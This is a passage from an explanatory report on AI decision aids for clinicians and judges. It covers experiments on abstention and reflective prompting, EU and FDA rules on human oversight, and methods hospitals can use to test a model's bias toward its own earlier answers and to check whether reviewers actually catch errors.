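A model that flags only likely errors takes up less of the expert's time. AI Consult, the Kenyan tool, works roughly this way, because only a red alert interrupts the clinician.

Withholding advice on some decisions can also affect how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 455 members of the public made eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and twice saw the message "No advice available". Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions.

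Among participants who rated their own financial skills highly, 53.3% switched to the recommended option if the AI had sometimes stayed silent, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among the other participants, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The confident participants also found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes stayed silent, which may be why they were more willing to take its advice.

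Two features of the experiment make the result harder to interpret. The researchers chose at random when the AI would give no advice, so the effect came from what people believed about the AI and not from better timing. When one group got no advice, the other got a recommendation to choose a different option, even if the participant's first choice was just as good. The AI that always gave advice may therefore have put people off by recommending needless changes. The confident participants were also not professionals, although their reluctance to take advice resembles that of the clinicians in Kenya.

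"No advice available" also differs from the absence of an alert in an error-detecting aid, which users may take to mean that the model found nothing wrong. If the physician has written "pneumonia" in the notes and no alert appears, the physician may be reassured even if the model has missed the clot too. Errors of omission in mammography arise this way. A message such as "not checked for pulmonary embolism" would be more informative than a blank screen, but it would bring back some of the reading that showing only alerts was meant to avoid.

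Another approach is to assign cases by how confident the expert and the model are. The conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, about a study of 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one measure, but showing them its results did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave those results too little weight. The AI's help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and radiologists performed worse with its advice when the AI was unsure.

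Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's assessment only when they are unsure. In the first group, the AI would make the decision alone, so it would no longer be a decision aid. The plan also depends on confidence scores that track accuracy, and a language model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

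### Aids that do not recommend one answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs meant to make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. The designs made people decide first, wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. They reduced overreliance more than adding only an explanation did, but users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

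A language model can ask questions instead of giving an answer. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested such an assistant in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a study of 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no AI, a second could consult a Gemini model if they wished, and a third had to consult it before answering. A fourth group also had to consult it, but the model had instructions to encourage reflection and not to give answers. It might ask, for example, what the user was assuming.

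Each scenario had two versions, and the difference between people's answers to them measured the bias. In the sunk-cost scenario, people had paid either $300 or $30 for a hotel meeting room before a better room became available for free. The table shows the effect of changing the version, in percentage points, for three of the groups.

| Scenario | No AI | Direct advice | Reflective questions |
|---|---|---|---|
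| Keeping a worse room because more money had gone into it | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Abandoning the better route after one unlucky journey | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Rejecting a cheap subscription once a useless third option appeared | 10 | 30 | 17 |
| Approving of diverting a train, but not of pushing a man, to save five people | 71 | 67 | 56 |

Direct advice greatly reduced the first two biases and also reduced anchoring. Mentioning a random high number instead of a low one raised people's median estimate of daily births in the United States by about 24,000 without AI but only about 2,000 with direct advice. In the subscription scenario, however, direct advice tripled the bias. The model's advice described the trick and then recommended the option the trick was designed to sell.

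Reflective questions had a statistically clear effect only on the moral dilemma, where they made people's answers to its two versions more alike. That isn't necessarily an improvement, since many philosophers think diverting a train and pushing a man are morally different.

The typical person also took longer with the reflective assistant, almost ten minutes compared with six without AI. Only 65% of those who started with it finished, compared with 94% without AI. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, these dropouts could reverse some of the results. When participants later faced similar problems without AI, those who had used either assistant were no less biased than those who had used neither.

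These results suggest that questions alone are a weak remedy when a problem has a right answer that the user doesn't know. Questions might work better for experts, who have more knowledge to draw on. Asking "What would you expect to see if this were a clot?" could remind a physician to check the patient's legs, but would do little for someone who didn't know the signs.

An aid could instead set out the evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to the expert. It would have to avoid ranking the options, because a ranking is a recommendation. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment often followed the first entry in a ranked list when it was wrong, even though every entry came with a justification. Even without a ranking, the aid is not neutral, because the model still chooses which options and evidence to include.

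Another option is a conditional strategy, which specifies what to do if later findings confirm or contradict its assumptions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an aid of this kind in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*. In one example, a 68-year-old patient needed constant oxygen and had lung cancer that appeared to have returned. Radiotherapy might control the tumour but could permanently damage the lungs.

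The aid ranked cautious local radiotherapy first, listed stronger treatment only under certain conditions, and kept gentler palliative care as a fallback. It made the choice depend on unanswered questions, such as whether a biopsy would confirm the recurrence and whether the lungs could tolerate the treatment. Local treatment would go ahead if the answers were favourable, and the plan would change to palliative care if they were not. If doubt remained, doctors would take the more cautious course and reassess.

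To test the aid, 250 physicians from 98 hospitals and other institutions in China each wrote plans for nine patients: three without help, three with reference material from the aid's knowledge base and three with the aid itself. Each plan's score, from 0 to 100, measured how fully it met the requirements a panel of senior doctors had set for that patient. Physicians averaged 53.40 without help, 61.05 with reference material and 66.27 with the aid. More than half of the improvement therefore came with the reference material alone. Beyond the reference material, the aid helped most with setting out alternative treatments and the conditions for choosing them.

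Part of that benefit comes from how the test is scored, because the aid produces alternatives and conditions, and plans that include them score higher. Wang and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients or whether physicians copied the aid's mistakes. The aid's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it, so physicians either rejected or overlooked much of what it suggested.

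Conditional plans could still help counter a model's bias toward its first answer. Suppose the model's first reply to the emergency physician had been, "Pneumonia is most likely. If the D-dimer is high, order a CT scan before relying on that diagnosis." If the result came back high, the context would already include a recommendation to order the scan. The physician could also check the new reply against that condition, making it easier to notice if the model had explained it away. None of these studies tested that use, and a plan can only include conditions that its author thought of. If the first reply hadn't mentioned a clot, it probably wouldn't have included a condition for the D-dimer.

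## Rules, tests and records for institutions

A physician controls what goes into each session, but the hospital chooses the model, sets the time available for checking its advice and decides what to record. Current rules mostly concern people who rely too much on a system and hardly address a model's bias towards its own earlier answers. An institution that wants to know the size of that bias therefore has to measure it.

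### The EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias. High-risk systems include certain systems for courts, asylum decisions and emergency triage, as well as AI in many medical devices. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

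This provision concerns the person, not the model. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone is weak protection. The article does not mention underreliance, which was the more common error among the Kenyan clinicians who received red alerts.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring independent re-evaluation in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work. The article has no similar rule for diagnoses or court judgments.

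The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of biased outputs "influencing input for future operations". This duty probably would not apply in the invented case, because the first answer affects the second through the context and the model itself stays the same. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. A regulator could argue that this broader duty covers self-attribution bias, although the text does not name it.

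The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for courts and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged aid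 without ever meeting these requirements, though replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change.

### The FDA's guidance on decision support

In the United States, the legal requirements for a decision aid depend largely on whether it is a medical device. Software for health professionals does not count as one if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support professionals' judgement without directing it. It must also let them independently review the basis for its recommendations. For this last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, explain in plain language how they built and validated the software, and show which facts about the patient are missing or unexpected.

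Software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the review criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to do the review. An aid sold to emergency departments for diagnosing possible clots would therefore probably count as a medical device. A hospital could not change that by adding a button to mark recommendations as reviewed.

The 2026 guidance is more lenient than its predecessor about software that gives only one recommendation. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that the 2022 version treated such software as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But a model that has overlooked a blood clot may present pneumonia as the only appropriate diagnosis, and that omission would distort the judgement of whether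 the exception applies.

Reviewing the basis of a recommendation is also harder when a language model wrote it. The physician can check the facts and guidelines the model mentions, but the model's stated reasons may not show that it ranked pneumonia first partly because it had done so an hour earlier. If the earlier answer counts as an input, a developer following the guidance should disclose it. The guidance does not discuss that situation, and its definition of automation bias covers only people.

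The FDA is considering how to regulate generative AI, including language models. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released in August 2026, sets no requirements, and the comment period ended on 19 October. According to a summary by the law firm Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA asks how to assess conversations that shift towards recommendations over several turns, and notes that these systems can give different outputs for similar prompts. Both points are relevant to the invented patient, but neither isolates the effect of a model's earlier answer. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

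### Guidance for judges

The current guidance for judges in England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), allows them to use AI in ways consistent with their duty to protect the integrity of the administration of justice. They remain personally responsible for anything produced in their name. Christopher McNall used AI on these terms in the tax case.

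The guidance therefore addresses a judge's reliance on AI, but not a model's bias towards its own earlier output. Its discussion of bias is about training data. A judge could ask a model for a summary, then a provisional view, then draft reasons, and comply with the guidance by checking the draft and taking responsibility for it. The guidance would not prompt the judge to find out whether the provisional view had biased the draft.

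Interim guidance for US federal courts cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, 2026) found that one in three federal judges surveyed permitted AI use in their chambers and one in four had no official policy. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that the National Center for State Courts knew of no state court system that required judges to take AI training.

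### A paired test before use

A hospital can measure the effect of an earlier recommendation on its own past cases:

1. Choose 400 cases, including some in which doctors could easily have missed a dangerous condition.
2. Give the model the facts that were available at first, and save its recommendation.
3. Add the later facts, such as the D-dimer result, and ask for a final recommendation with the earlier one in the context.
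4. Ask for a final recommendation from exactly the same facts in a fresh context.
5. Run both prompts again without changing anything.

Suppose the final recommendation differs between the two formats in 48 cases (12%) and between two runs of the same prompt in 20 cases (5%), whichever format the hospital repeats. If the earlier recommendation had no effect, the two formats would still disagree in about 5% of cases, as two runs of the same prompt do. The earlier recommendation therefore caused an estimated 7 percentage points of extra disagreement, or 28 cases.

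With 400 cases, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 3 to 11 points. With 100 cases and the same percentages, it would run from about −1 to 15, so the hospital could not rule out chance as the explanation for the gap.

Repeating only one of the formats can give a misleading baseline, because a model may be more consistent when it can see its earlier answer. Suppose that for one kind of patient, the model recommends a scan in 30% of fresh runs but never when it can see its earlier advice against one. The formats then disagree 30% of the time. Two fresh runs disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so using them as the baseline would give a gap of −12 points even though the earlier advice has a large effect. Averaging the disagreement within each format solves the problem:

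gap = D_between − ½(D_with + D_without)

Here D_between is how often the two formats disagree. D_with is how often repeated runs disagree with each other when the earlier recommendation is included, and D_without is how often they disagree when it is left out. In this example, the gap is 30 − ½(0 + 42), or 9 points. Apart from sampling error, the gap is zero only if both formats produce each recommendation equally often for every case.

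The example also shows why the gap does not measure the share of patients affected. The earlier advice lowered the chance of a scan by 30 points for every patient of this kind, but the gap was only 9 points. A 7-point gap could come from complete reversals in 7% of cases or from smaller changes in probability across many more.

The gap does not show whether the changes were good or bad either, so the hospital has to score correctness too. These are three possible results for the same 48 cases:

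| Right only without the earlier recommendation | Right only with it | Wrong both times | Effect of the earlier recommendation on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 8 | −5 points |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | No change |
| 10 | 30 | 8 | +5 points |

If the earlier recommendation were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about twice in a thousand tests. Such a split would give the hospital good reason to use fresh contexts for final recommendations if the earlier recommendation mostly did harm, or to keep the earlier text if it mostly helped.

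The 352 cases in which the formats agree also need scoring for accuracy. If both runs miss a clot, a test that measured only change would count the case as a success.

Experts should score the recommendations without knowing which format produced them. Where possible, they should compare each recommendation with what later happened to the patient, because the doctor's decision at the time may have been wrong. They should also record how serious each error was, since an unnecessary scan and a missed clot do not do the same harm. The hospital should decide what result is acceptable before it runs the test.

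This test measures the model, not how doctors respond to it. A possible next step is shadow deployment, in which the model runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists this among the methods in the FDA's discussion paper, along with testing on real data from past patients. The paired test also needs repeating after changes to the model or its standing instructions, and a hospital that uses a commercial service should make sure the supplier tells it about these changes.

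### What to record

Records let the hospital check whether the aid performs as well in use as it did in the test. Five items are particularly useful:

| Record | What it lets the hospital do |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including earlier replies, standing instructions and the model's version | Rerun the case in a fresh context |
| The full option set, in its original order | Find diagnoses or actions the model left out |
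| The expert's answer before seeing the advice | Distinguish independent agreement from influence |
| The final decision | Compare it with the advice and with what happened to the patient |
| The reason for any override | Find facts the model lacked or advice that experts often misjudge |

The recorded prompt has to be the text the model received. If the software replaced a long conversation with a summary, the hospital needs to keep both the summary and the original, or nobody can tell that the summary omitted the week in bed.

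Ordinary software logs do not contain the doctor's first answer, so it is the record hospitals are most likely to lack. Without it, a match between the doctor's diagnosis and the model's is hard to interpret, as in the PreA trial. Recording it for every patient may take too much time, but recording it for even a random tenth of cases would help. The doctor should save this first answer where the model cannot read it.

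Requiring a reason only for overrides can itself bias people toward accepting a model's advice. A doctor who can accept advice with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it has an incentive to accept. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of acceptances would reduce that incentive and might reveal doctors who accept advice without checking it.

Hospitals also need records of the oversight itself. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they have authority to decide, when they should intervene and where they can escalate a problem. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for mistakes whose consequences take longer to appear, such as a missed cancer.

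### What an override rate can show

Suppose doctors override 4% of a model's recommendations. The advice may be good and the doctors may be catching most of the mistakes, or they may be approving almost everything without looking. The override rate depends on both the advice and the checking:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × r

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones that doctors override, and r is the share of right ones that they override. The same rate can result from very different values of c and r. In the following made-up example, two wards each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Assume that overriding wrong advice always leads to a right decision, and that overriding right advice always leads to a wrong one.

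| | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Override rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful ward | 38 of 50 | 2 of 950 | 4% | 14 |
| Careless ward | 2 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 4% | 86 |
| Advice always followed | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 0% | 50 |

The careless ward does worse than it would if its doctors followed every recommendation. A high override rate is not reassuring either, because reviewers thought the Kenyan clinicians were usually wrong to reject red alerts.

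A hospital can estimate c, the share of wrong advice that doctors catch, by inserting known errors into some recommendations and counting how many the doctors override. If they catch 45 of 60, the estimate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. For safety, the hospital should use simulated or closed cases, or software that reveals the error before anyone can act on it.

Planted mistakes may be easier to notice than the model's own, so the best ones to plant are real errors from the paired test. The hospital should also include correct but surprising recommendations, because otherwise a doctor who rejects everything unusual would get a perfect score. Doctors who know about the test may check more carefully than usual.

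In a blind review, another expert assesses a random sample of real cases without seeing the model's advice or the doctor's decision. Comparing the expert's assessment with the advice and the decision shows how often the advice was wrong and how often doctors rejected good advice. Hall Render lists a similar measure, sample-based review by independent clinicians, among the FDA's ideas for monitoring devices after release. The sample must include accepted recommendations and cases without an alert, or the review will miss errors of omission.

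Blind reviewers can also be wrong or disagree with one another. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain only about five errors, too few to measure how well doctors catch them. A hospital benefits from using both seeding and blind review, because seeding can supply more errors and blind review shows how common real ones are.

### When human review is only nominal

An institution might require a person to approve every recommendation and still make no better decisions. That person then takes the blame for errors they had little chance of preventing. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, made this objection to human oversight policies in 2022. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes up his alternative, institutional oversight, which requires an institution to justify and evaluate a system and to submit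 the proposal to use it for democratic review and approval.

Reviewers often lack time. The specialists in the PreA trial spent about 15 seconds on each report, which might be enough to notice a wrong allergy but is unlikely to reveal a missing diagnosis. In Kenya, the median visit was 3.4 minutes longer with AI Consult, which would add about an hour and 40 minutes to the day of a clinician who sees 30 patients. If a hospital introduces an aid to save time and leaves no time for checking, careful review is unlikely. More time does not guarantee careful review, though, since flawed advice misled even the relatively unhurried physicians in Pakistan.

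A reviewer's authority may be only formal. The German banks that used SCHUFA's scores could have lent to people with low scores but almost never did. Managers who count unresolved alerts can also pressure clinicians to accept them. Judges have ample authority, but it does not help them recognise an omission in a summary.

Information may be the hardest of these to provide. An asylum caseworker who reads only a model's summary cannot tell what it left out. The Nigerian health workers could change their plans freely but were barely better than chance at picking out good advice, so more authority would not have helped them.

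This evidence supports the objection to nominal review, but people can still contribute what a model misses. In Zöller and colleagues' study, individual physicians named about a third of the diagnoses that a model had missed, without having seen its list. A physician at the bedside can also notice a swollen leg that nobody described to the model, which no evaluation before use could do. Institutional oversight therefore cannot replace review of individual cases.

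The law can discourage nominal review by not counting it as review, as the ICO's draft guidance does. Holding a judge or doctor personally responsible gives them a reason to check the model's recommendation, but not the time or information to do so.

A hospital can test its reviewers as well as the model. If they catch only two of 50 deliberately planted errors, the hospital should not describe their approval as a safeguard. It could give them more time, show them the original records or have them answer before they see the advice, and then repeat the test. If they do no better, the hospital should limit the aid to tasks where its unreviewed errors would be acceptable. If it keeps using the aid as before, the managers who saw the results and approved its use should bear most of the responsibility for the missed errors.
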